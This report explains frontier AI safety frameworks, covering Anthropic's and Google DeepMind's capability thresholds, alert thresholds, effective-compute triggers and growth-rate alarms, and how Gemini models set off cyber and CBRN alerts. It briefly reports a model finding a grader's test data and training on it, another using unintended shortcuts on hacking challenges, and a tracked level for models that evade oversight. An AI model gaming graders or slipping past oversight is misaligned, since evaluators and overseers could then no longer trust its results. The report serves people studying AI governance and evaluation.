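# Early-warning thresholds, effective-compute triggers and growth-rate alarms for AI capability

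## What are early-warning signals for AI capability, and why might a fixed level come too late?

Early-warning signals for AI capability are measurements meant to show that an AI model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. They grew out of a practice that AI companies took up in 2023, in which a company publishes which abilities it would treat as dangerous and which safeguards it would put in place if one of its models had them. These abilities typically include helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, mounting serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

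The document that contains these promises is called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but legislators have since built on such documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, gives California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

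A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained its thresholds as if-then rules: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. Some thresholds are fairly exact. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a model as showing early signs of self-replication if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks. Others are closer to verbal descriptions, such as access to the model "substantially" raising the risk of catastrophic misuse. Both kinds are attractive because they let the developer put off expensive measures until a model warrants them and give outsiders something definite to hold the developer to.

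### What a test can establish

Developers run evaluations to check models for dangerous capabilities, but few of these involve the dangerous act. Testers usually choose a task that any model with the dangerous ability could surely do. If a model cannot do it, the model very likely lacks the ability. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains this reasoning.

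In an April 2026 trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons background to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who worked with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten who worked with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not meet Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result, which was an average below 1.8.

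A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not manage to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it covers the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) that testers use to get a model's best performance. Elicitation can make a very large difference. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a small piece of chip-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equal to forty, so the same model landed below the eight-hour mark or above the forty-hour mark depending on the scaffold.

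A measured capability level is best read as a lower bound. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so its threshold counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the specified level with extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of its training cost. METR sets a stricter standard. It asks testers to show that a task is "robustly" out of reach, even after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the full model weights and code might make. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low.

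Scores can also overstate capability. In a forecasting task, for instance, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic caught this and discarded the runs. Such cheating is a reason to doubt a model's successes, but it doesn't make its failures any more reassuring.

### Why "below the threshold" can leave too little time

Suppose a developer tests its model in January, finds it below the threshold and schedules the next test for July. The safeguards the model would need above the threshold take nine months to build. The model crosses the threshold in March. The developer learns of this in July, starts building, and finishes the following April, thirteen months after the crossing. Starting right after the January test would have cut that delay to seven months. To be ready in time, the developer would have had to start the previous June, well before the January test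 found the model below the threshold.

The figures are invented, but each part of the example occurs in practice. Developers test at intervals because tests are slow and costly. Anthropic noted in 2023 that serious evaluations probably require fine-tuning, that testing a model in the middle of training takes effort, and that models come in discrete sizes, so a developer can overshoot a threshold at which it meant to stop. Testing more often shortens the time a crossing can go unnoticed, but rushed tests are more likely to miss one. Anthropic had promised evaluations every three months, and it completed one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

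In September 2023, Anthropic expected that its next tier of safeguards might become relevant within a year or two, and warned that meeting it would take substantial effort and planning. Thirteen months later, the company said it was still building the filters and monitoring systems for that tier, so nine months looks like an optimistic estimate of the time needed.

Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and new tools can also make a model more capable after it has been tested, without another large training run, and a model already on sale can turn out to be more capable than its last test suggested. In 2023, Anthropic wrote a procedure for that case, which was to halt deployment to new customers and then check existing uses for emergencies.

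Early warning is useful even if a developer has committed to pause at every threshold, as the 2023 policy did. The developer could build the safeguards during the pause and lose only time, but a pause cannot undo an overshoot that has already happened in training, and competition gives the developer a strong reason to avoid pausing. The commitment has also loosened, and early warning matters more when a pause is less automatic. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it, which implies that the policy does not always require a pause.

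### Headroom, buffer and lead time

Headroom is the distance between a model's measured capability and a capability threshold, in the units of the test. In the virus trial, if the benchmark of 1.8 mistakes were used as the threshold, Mythos Preview's headroom would be 2.5 mistakes. Because measured capability is a lower bound, the actual headroom may be smaller than the test suggests.

A safety buffer is the gap a developer deliberately leaves between the capability level at which its tests raise an alarm and the higher level it is worried about. The buffer has to be larger than the growth the developer expects between two tests, so that a model that narrowly escapes detection at one test is still below the higher level at the next. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer and planned to test at every fourfold increase, both measured in effective compute (roughly, the training compute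 that a baseline method would need to reach the same performance). A year later, it reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict the size of a buffer. It had relied on past observations and rough estimates, which it thought acceptable while capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale.

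Developers ultimately care about lead time, the time between a warning and the moment the model reaches the threshold. Estimating lead time from headroom requires an estimate of how fast capability is improving, which is hard to pin down. In the virus trial, the average number of critical mistakes was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If the next model brought another drop as large as the latest one, it would almost reach the benchmark. At the average rate over both steps, the benchmark is about four models away. The groups were small and worked under slightly different conditions, so neither estimate deserves much weight, but they illustrate how the same headroom can mean different lead times.

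### Three kinds of signal

An alert threshold is a level set below a capability threshold. When a model crosses it, the developer assesses the model more closely and prepares a response plan, though the safeguards for the capability threshold may still be unfinished. Google DeepMind is the main user of alert thresholds. From the start, its early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a capability threshold, had a "pass" condition to flag that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. An alert threshold is still a fixed level, and poor elicitation can hide that a model has crossed it just as easily as it can for a capability threshold.

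A reassessment trigger is a specified change that requires a new full assessment. The standard example is Anthropic's 2023 rule, which requires a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute. METR's template uses the same multiple. Reaching the trigger means that the last assessment is out of date, not that the model is dangerous. Since a model can also improve through better tools and fine-tuning, both documents also set a calendar deadline for reassessment.

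A growth-rate alarm goes off when capability is rising quickly, whatever its current level. The clearest case so far is the slope ratio that Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview, which divides the recent rate of capability growth by an earlier rate. A ratio of 1 would mean steady growth. Anthropic reported values between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the earlier period from the recent one. Such an alarm is appealing because it can go off while every model is still far below every threshold, but that is also a reason to doubt how much it proves. Anthropic attached no automatic safeguard to the ratio; a high value calls for investigation.

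### Speed as a sign and speed as a danger

People often confuse two different reasons for watching how fast AI capability grows. One is that fast growth brings a model closer to some other threshold that worries the developer, such as one for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, allows for more frequent tests, or for moving the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small.

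The other reason is that rapid progress may itself be the harm, or the start of it. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could keep accelerating until no one can respond in time. For this reason, one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, its term for capability thresholds, is for a model whose use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

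Whether the cause of a speedup matters depends on the threshold. Suppose a company buys twice as many chips and its models start improving much faster. This is a genuine warning for its biological-weapons threshold, which the models will reach sooner whatever the cause. But it doesn't count towards a threshold for AI speeding up its own development, because the extra chips caused the speedup. Anthropic makes this point about its own threshold, which covers only the acceleration that AI contributes. More staff, better tools or more compute could set off an alarm based on the overall pace. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace to rule out AI-driven acceleration, because AI can't have sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up at all. A developer can investigate a growth-rate alarm, correctly conclude that AI didn't cause the speedup, and still have less time than it thought before reaching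 its other thresholds.

### From levels to rates

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It drew on ideas from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, and already combined capability thresholds with a safety buffer and an effective-compute trigger. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, promising in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) to run early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. The framework's first version also treated speed as a danger, with a level for models that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, introduced the term "alert threshold".

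Measured growth was the last type of signal to appear, with the slope ratio of April 2026. By then Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each revised their rules several times. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most recent, took effect on 8 July.

For most of this history, developers announced only whether a new model was over or under the threshold. Stating how fast their models are improving and how much headroom remains would be harder to get right, because nobody can measure either one well. Would it give developers, governments or the public a warning that the level alone does not, early enough for them to act?

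## How does Google DeepMind's alert threshold work, and what happened when models reached it?

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so that testing can alert it before a model reaches the dangerous level. Between March 2025 and February 2026, models in its Gemini family reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google eventually judged that none of these models had reached a CCL. It was unsure at first about CBRN, and had redefined that level by the time it announced its verdict.

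Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a short public document on how the company built and tested that model, explains the reasoning behind the alert threshold. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. The reliability of that assumption depends on the safety buffer between the threshold and the CCL.

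### From a new model to a response plan

The current rules are in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. Suppose Google is selling a Gemini model and finishes another round of post-training on it, which is the training after the main run that shapes how the model behaves.

Google first makes a material capability change assessment to check whether a new version of a model differs enough from the last fully tested one to need testing again. Staff look at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google does a full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine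 its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. An entirely new frontier model gets the full assessment before its first release outside the company, although Google can make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

Google's full assessment, which it calls a critical capability assessment, centres on early warning evaluations that test for the specific threats Google has identified in each domain. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, because outsiders will probably use it that way too. Google then compares the results with the alert threshold for each CCL. The threshold need not be a test score, since expert opinion and other information can also count towards it. The glossary to version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs.

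When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts if needed. Google then writes a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards, such as protecting the model's weights from theft and monitoring its users for misuse. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead include a new alert threshold.

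An alert starts the investigation and the preparations, but it does not block a release. Google treats a model as acceptable for deployment if it has reached neither a CCL nor a Tracked Capability Level, a lower level introduced in version 3.1. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google must review the remaining risk and approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before releasing it. Google ties the full assessment to release outside the company. It runs parts of its risk process throughout development, but version 3.1 sets no deadline for fully assessing a model that only Google's own staff use.

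### From fixed intervals to judgement

The first version of the framework, from May 2024, was more exact about timing. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (performance expressed as training compute) and after every three months of fine-tuning. A footnote set a matching buffer by calling for tests that the company was confident a model would "pass" before it came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. Outsiders could not check whether the tests achieved this, but they knew how much warning the tests were meant to give.

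Google dropped both numbers in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025, at about the time they were due to take effect. It had planned to have the framework working by early 2025. Instead of the numbers, Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. This version also introduced the clause about speed, which lets Google test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the safety buffer.

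To illustrate the clause's purpose, suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, the CCL is at 80, and models gain 10 points between rounds of testing. An alert threshold at 70 is just sufficient, because a model that scores 69 without triggering the alert will reach only 79 by the next round. If models start gaining 20 points between rounds, the same model could reach 89, above the CCL, by the next round. Google can fix this by testing twice as often, which brings the gain between rounds back to 10 points, or by lowering the alert threshold to 60.

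Under the 2024 rule, faster growth in effective compute would have brought the next test forward automatically, whereas the clause requires somebody at Google to notice that progress has sped up and decide to act. Google has kept the clause in every version since but has never stated what rate of progress would be too fast or how it measures that rate.

Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, tied testing to events. Google DeepMind would assess a new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 narrowed this by also requiring that the improvement could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, from February 2026, still refers to testing at fixed intervals as well as after large jumps, but doesn't give their length.

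Google has also loosened its response to an alert. In version 1.0, if a model passed the tests before its safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or use other protocols, such as more precise tests, to make sure no model reached a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, Google said only that a response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence, so the only point where a release has to wait is the review at the CCL itself. For a model that has set off an alert but is still far from the CCL, Google proposed additional capability assessments in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but in version 3.1 it proposes updating the alert threshold.

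### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind (2025) explained Tracked Capability Levels in a note added in April 2026 to its announcement of version 3.0. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, sums them up as a way to track some risks earlier. The summary is accurate, but it makes the levels easy to confuse with alert thresholds.

Reaching an alert threshold matters because the model or its successor may soon be dangerous, even if the model is not dangerous yet. A Tracked Capability Level, by contrast, marks a harm that matters in itself, which Google classes as "significant" but not "severe". If a model reaches the tracked level for CBRN, Google must review the remaining risk before release, even if it is certain that the model will never come near the CCL. Google's early warning evaluations also measure how close a model is to a tracked level, but Google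 sets alert thresholds only for CCLs.

There are two tracked levels so far, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. Stealth and situational awareness are the abilities to get around basic oversight and to use facts about the setting in which the model is running. A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

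Versions 2.0 and 3.0 used nearly the same sentence to define a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google has therefore moved this ability to a lower category but attached firmer consequences to it. In version 3.0, the level was only illustrative and had no bearing on whether Google could release a model. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the tracked level gets periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google.

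### The cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google launched it in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of the company's public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

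This CCL is Cyber Uplift Level 1, which Google defined at the time as helping with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. A separate cyber CCL covered carrying out attacks autonomously. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an outside comparison of AI developers, records that the uplift alert was triggered but neither cyber CCL was reached.

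Google's main measure is the key skills benchmark, a set of 50 hacking challenges it developed with an outside firm. The challenges cover four skills: gathering information about a target, writing attack tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Twelve are hard enough to challenge an experienced professional. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works through several lines of reasoning in parallel, also met the alert threshold. The model solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. By then, Google had put safeguards in place and was testing more often.

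Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that the model used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but the company counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. With only one hard challenge left unsolved, the benchmark had little room to measure further improvement. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete, multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. From these preliminary results, Google concluded that the model was past the alert threshold but below the CCL.

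It is hard to tell from the jump from 6 to 11 how fast the models improved, because the test conditions also changed. Google counts a challenge as solved if any one attempt succeeds, and it gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 75. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge about 39% of the time with 50 attempts and 63% of the time with 100. Having fewer attempts may partly explain why Deep Think scored below the best Gemini 2.5 result. Gemini 3 Pro also had more steps per attempt and new tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that its results are not strictly comparable across models, and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the test constant, which is sensible for spotting a dangerous model.

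The harder challenges do not yet measure headroom either, because a model that completes almost every stage of every attack would score 0 out of 13, the same as a model that fails at the first stage. Google's model scores near the top of one test and at the bottom of another, and neither result shows how much further the model has to go.

In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but remained between the alert threshold and the CCL. Because of the earlier alerts, Google did extra testing of the model with and without Deep Think mode. The model did worse with Deep Think once Google accounted for running costs, and the mode did not appear to make it more capable even with a lot of computing time. Google published no cyber score for either setting.

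By then, the cyber alert had been on for almost eleven months without any model reaching the CCL. That looks like a false alarm, or at least a very early one, since the threshold is meant to indicate that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. But Google also changed the CCL during those months. In version 3.0, it replaced the criterion of a tenfold cost reduction with one of enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", and it dropped the separate CCL for autonomous attacks. Nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would have reached the old level.

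A long-running alert also creates more work for Google, which has to check every new model against the CCL directly. Under its reasoning, Google can assume that the next models are safe only while the current one is below the alert threshold.

### The CBRN alert

Deep Think set off the first CBRN alert, in August 2025. Google had run its full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry. Experts who asked it open-ended questions often got more detailed answers than before, and they found it would help an attacker with some stages of some routes to a weapon.

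Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, and that it needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the CCL. The buffer between the two is meant to prevent this uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched four months earlier, had not triggered the CBRN alert, so by Google's reasoning its immediate successors should have been safely below the CCL. For a time, Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached both levels at once, which would have meant the alert gave no lead time.

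Google released Deep Think anyway, with an internal safety case and additional safeguards, which included blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use, suspending abusive accounts and hiring people to try to break the protections. Its security for the model's weights already met the framework's recommended standard for that CCL. Google could treat the model as though it might have reached the CCL only because these measures were ready or nearly ready. If they had taken another nine months to build, Google would have had to choose between a long delay and releasing the model without them.

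In November 2025, Google reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL, and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold "under the updated FSF" (version 3.0). Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks, with a notable improvement over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. Experts who tried to get weapons help from the model found that it mostly saved time finding information already on the web. Outside testers also found that it saved time for people with technical training, but that it helped others little and sometimes hindered them.

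Google kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both models were below the alert threshold. By Gemini 3.1 Pro, its description of the model's answers had changed from "accurate and occasionally actionable" to "highly accurate and actionable", although the instructions for critical stages were still incomplete.

### The other domains

Google has announced no alerts for AI research, manipulation or misalignment (the risk that a model works against the people in charge of it). It tests AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that take people several hours each. A score of 1 means the model matched a human-written solution. Google runs five of the seven tasks and combines the results of sixteen two-hour attempts at each. Deep Think scored 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. On one task, speeding up a training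 script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

Google described 1.04 as "substantially below" the alert threshold, so the threshold must be well above the human solution's score. It said only that 1.27 was below the threshold. The score rose by 0.08 from August to November 2025 and by 0.23 from November to February. Part of the second increase may come from the Deep Think mode, which Google switched on for the Gemini 3.1 Pro test. Google did not publish the threshold, so outsiders can't calculate a lead time from these figures.

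The manipulation test for Gemini 3 Pro involved 610 people. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. In one condition, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people. Google compared how much the groups changed their minds and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The table shows the results for all domains, from the Google DeepMind card for Deep Think, the Gemini 3 Pro report and the Google DeepMind card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

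| Model | Domain | Test and result | Alert threshold | CCL | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Cyber | Best Gemini 2.5 result: 6 of 12 hard challenges | Reached | Not reached | Added safeguards, tested more often |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN | Higher benchmark scores than earlier models; some help with some stages | Reached | Undecided at release, later judged not reached | Added safeguards and a safety case, then released it |
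| | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Reached | Not reached | Kept safeguards, continued more frequent tests |
| | AI research | RE-Bench 0.96 | No alert announced | Not reached | – |
| | Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness tasks, 1 of 4 stealth tasks | No alert announced | Not reached | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | CBRN | Little help beyond saving time | Not reached, under the new definition | Not reached | Kept safeguards |
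| | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 full attacks | Reached | Not reached | Kept safeguards |
| | Manipulation | No significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached | Continued monitoring |
| | AI research | RE-Bench 1.04 | Not reached | Not reached | – |
| | Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness tasks, 1 of 4 stealth tasks | No alert announced | Not reached | – |
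| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | CBRN | Actionable information, but incomplete for critical stages | Not reached | Not reached | Kept safeguards |
| | Cyber | Better than Gemini 3 Pro; no score published | Reached | Not reached | Extra tests, kept safeguards |
| | Manipulation | Odds of changing beliefs up to 3.6 times those of the non-AI group, as for Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached | – |
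| | AI research | RE-Bench 1.27 | Not reached | Not reached | – |
| | Misalignment | Almost 100% on three situational awareness tasks, inconsistent on the others | Not reached | Not reached | – |

The table ends in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, has since added several Flash models and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Can the line recede as models approach it?

The newer clause lets Google update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, so the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the threshold was too low. If Google raises the threshold every time a model reaches it, the alarm will never lead to anything. The clause will in practice make the alarm less sensitive, because it applies when a model has set off the alarm and Google thinks the danger is still far away. The speed clause, by contrast, can make the alarm more sensitive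 by lowering the threshold or adding tests.

Every alert in the table came before the clause took effect in April 2026, so none of them tests it directly. The CBRN case is the nearest thing to a precedent. Deep Think reached the alert threshold on 1 August 2025. On 22 September, Google replaced the CCL's definition. The old definition covered significantly helping a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols, so as to substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. In November, a model that did better than Deep Think on some biology tests did not reach the alert threshold.

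Google says the new definition better matches real-world harm because it estimates how much extra harm would result from a model, while the earlier method looked mainly at what the model could do in isolation. It generally makes sense to be able to revise an alert threshold, since it is a guess about the test score at which danger starts to get close, and the first guess will often be wrong. If better evidence shows that the danger is further off, keeping the old threshold would leave the alarm on permanently, and staff would learn to ignore it. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether AI models help novices with real laboratory work. Such a trial is much closer to the actual danger than a multiple-choice test.

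This answer is more convincing for cyber than for CBRN. Google commissioned harder cyber challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy, and it kept the alert in place. It also published the results of both sets, so outsiders can see that Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessors on the old challenges and failed the new ones. For CBRN, Google changed the definition and its conclusion at the same time. It reasonably withheld the details of its threat scenarios to avoid helping attackers, but it could have stated whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert threshold under the old definition. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the new measurement is better or just more lenient.

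The objection is much weaker in this instance because Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place, and moving a threshold back does the most damage when protections are relaxed too. However, Google kept the safeguards as a precaution, and its rules allow a model below every CCL and tracked level to be released without them. The new tracked level for CBRN may close some of this gap, since it could catch a model that provides real help but not enough to cause severe harm.

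A more basic problem is that the clause refers to distance, while the buffer is meant to leave enough time. On the made-up scale, with the CCL at 80 and the alert threshold at 60, a model that scores 62 is 18 points short of the CCL. If models gain 10 points between tests, Google could safely raise the threshold to 70. If they gain 20, the next model may be past the CCL before anyone tests it, and the threshold should stay at 60. Google says it would update the threshold only to keep the buffer "appropriate", which leaves room to consider speed, but it doesn't define "distant" or commit to estimating the rate of progress first. If Google published the old threshold, the new one and the assumed rate of progress with each change, outsiders could check whether the new buffer is large enough.

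## How does a trigger set in effective compute work?

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a rule requiring a new full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It kept the rule through version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force from 14 May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Google DeepMind briefly had a similar rule with a sixfold interval, and OpenAI's first framework had one with a twofold interval.

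METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares the three companies' frameworks, notes that all three also called for tests at regular intervals. To apply the compute trigger, a developer needs a measure of how much its models have improved since the last assessment and a curve that translates that improvement into compute. It does not need to know how far its models are from a dangerous level.

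### What effective compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On its own it understates progress, because developers also find better training methods, so this year's model can beat last year's with the same compute. Effective compute includes both the operations used and the improvements in methods. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

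Anthropic defined effective compute more exactly in a footnote to version 2.2. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. In a footnote to the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind described a single metric that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

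Suppose a developer trains a new model with an improved method and twice the compute of its last one. If the old method would have needed four times the last model's compute to match the new one, effective compute has risen fourfold. The extra compute accounts for one doubling and the better method for the other.

The developer can calculate the fourfold figure by multiplying the growth in compute by an estimate of how much the new method saves. It can also measure the model's performance and use the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline method would have needed to match it. Anthropic based its trigger on performance. This avoids estimating the savings from each new technique, but the result depends on the test data and the curve. During pretraining, Anthropic planned to track the model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding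 and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric with a similar one.

### From a fall in loss to a compute factor

In 2023 Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of what it would track. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. To find the scaling law, a developer trains several models with the baseline method on different budgets and fits a curve through their losses. In its simplest form the curve is

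L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a constant and b sets how steeply loss falls as compute grows.

If the developer multiplies compute by K, the formula multiplies loss by K^(−b). Writing r for the new loss divided by the old one gives r = K^(−b), and solving for K gives

K = r^(−1/b)

This is the whole conversion. The developer measures r, takes b from the fitted curve and calculates K.

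With b = 0.05, quadrupling compute multiplies loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933. A 6.7% fall in loss therefore counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute. If the baseline model has a loss of 2.00, a new model sets off the trigger when its loss reaches 1.87, whether the improvement came from more chips, more data or a better algorithm.

The exponent −1/b is −20 in this example, and raising a number to the twentieth power magnifies small errors. If the developer measures a fall in loss of 6% instead of 6.7%, K is 3.4 and the fourfold trigger isn't reached. An error in b has a similar effect. The same 6.7% fall equals about 5.7x at b = 0.04 and 3.2x at b = 0.06, so a developer that fitted 0.04 would reach the trigger after a 5.4% fall, while one that fitted 0.06 would need an 8% fall. These exponents are illustrative, but two careful teams could easily disagree by that much about the same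 models, and one would then order a full assessment when the other would not.

The shape of the curve also matters. Some text is unpredictable however good the model, so a developer may prefer a curve that levels off at a floor. With a floor of 1.5, a baseline loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.2 for the part of the loss above the floor, this curve is exactly as steep at the baseline as the simple one with b = 0.05. Results from models of similar size would hardly distinguish the two. But on the simple curve, each 6.7% fall in loss takes 4 times the compute, while on the curve with a floor, the first such fall takes 4.8 times and the next takes another 8 times. If the curve with a floor was correct, a developer relying on the simple one would believe it was testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, when the increase between the first and second tests was actually eightfold.

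### Why sixfold compute is only about double the size

Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, though it cautioned that the two have no direct relationship. A short calculation gives nearly the same range. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training uses each parameter to process each piece of text, so compute grows in proportion to the model's size times the amount of data. If the developer increases the data in step with the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Six times the compute then allows a model 2.45 times as large (the square root of 6), close to the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, a model twice as large takes four times the compute, and better algorithms or extra data could supply the remaining factor of 1.5.

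By the same calculation, Anthropic's fourfold trigger corresponds to a model twice the size, and a twofold trigger to one about 1.4 times the size. A developer could pass either threshold partway through a single large training run. Anthropic anticipated this in version 1.0 and promised to test after every fourfold jump, even in the middle of training.

### Anthropic's procedure in version 2.2

Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, which it could apply to new models and to models already in use. Its purpose was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if it satisfied either of two conditions:

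- its effective compute was at least four times higher, judged by automated tests in the domains that matter for risk; or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic introduced these two conditions in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, and kept them unchanged in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment at his discretion.

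Anthropic measured growth in effective compute from the last fully assessed model. If each new model used 60% more than the one before, the third would reach 4.1x the baseline and require a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could have kept releasing models at that rate without ever setting off the trigger.

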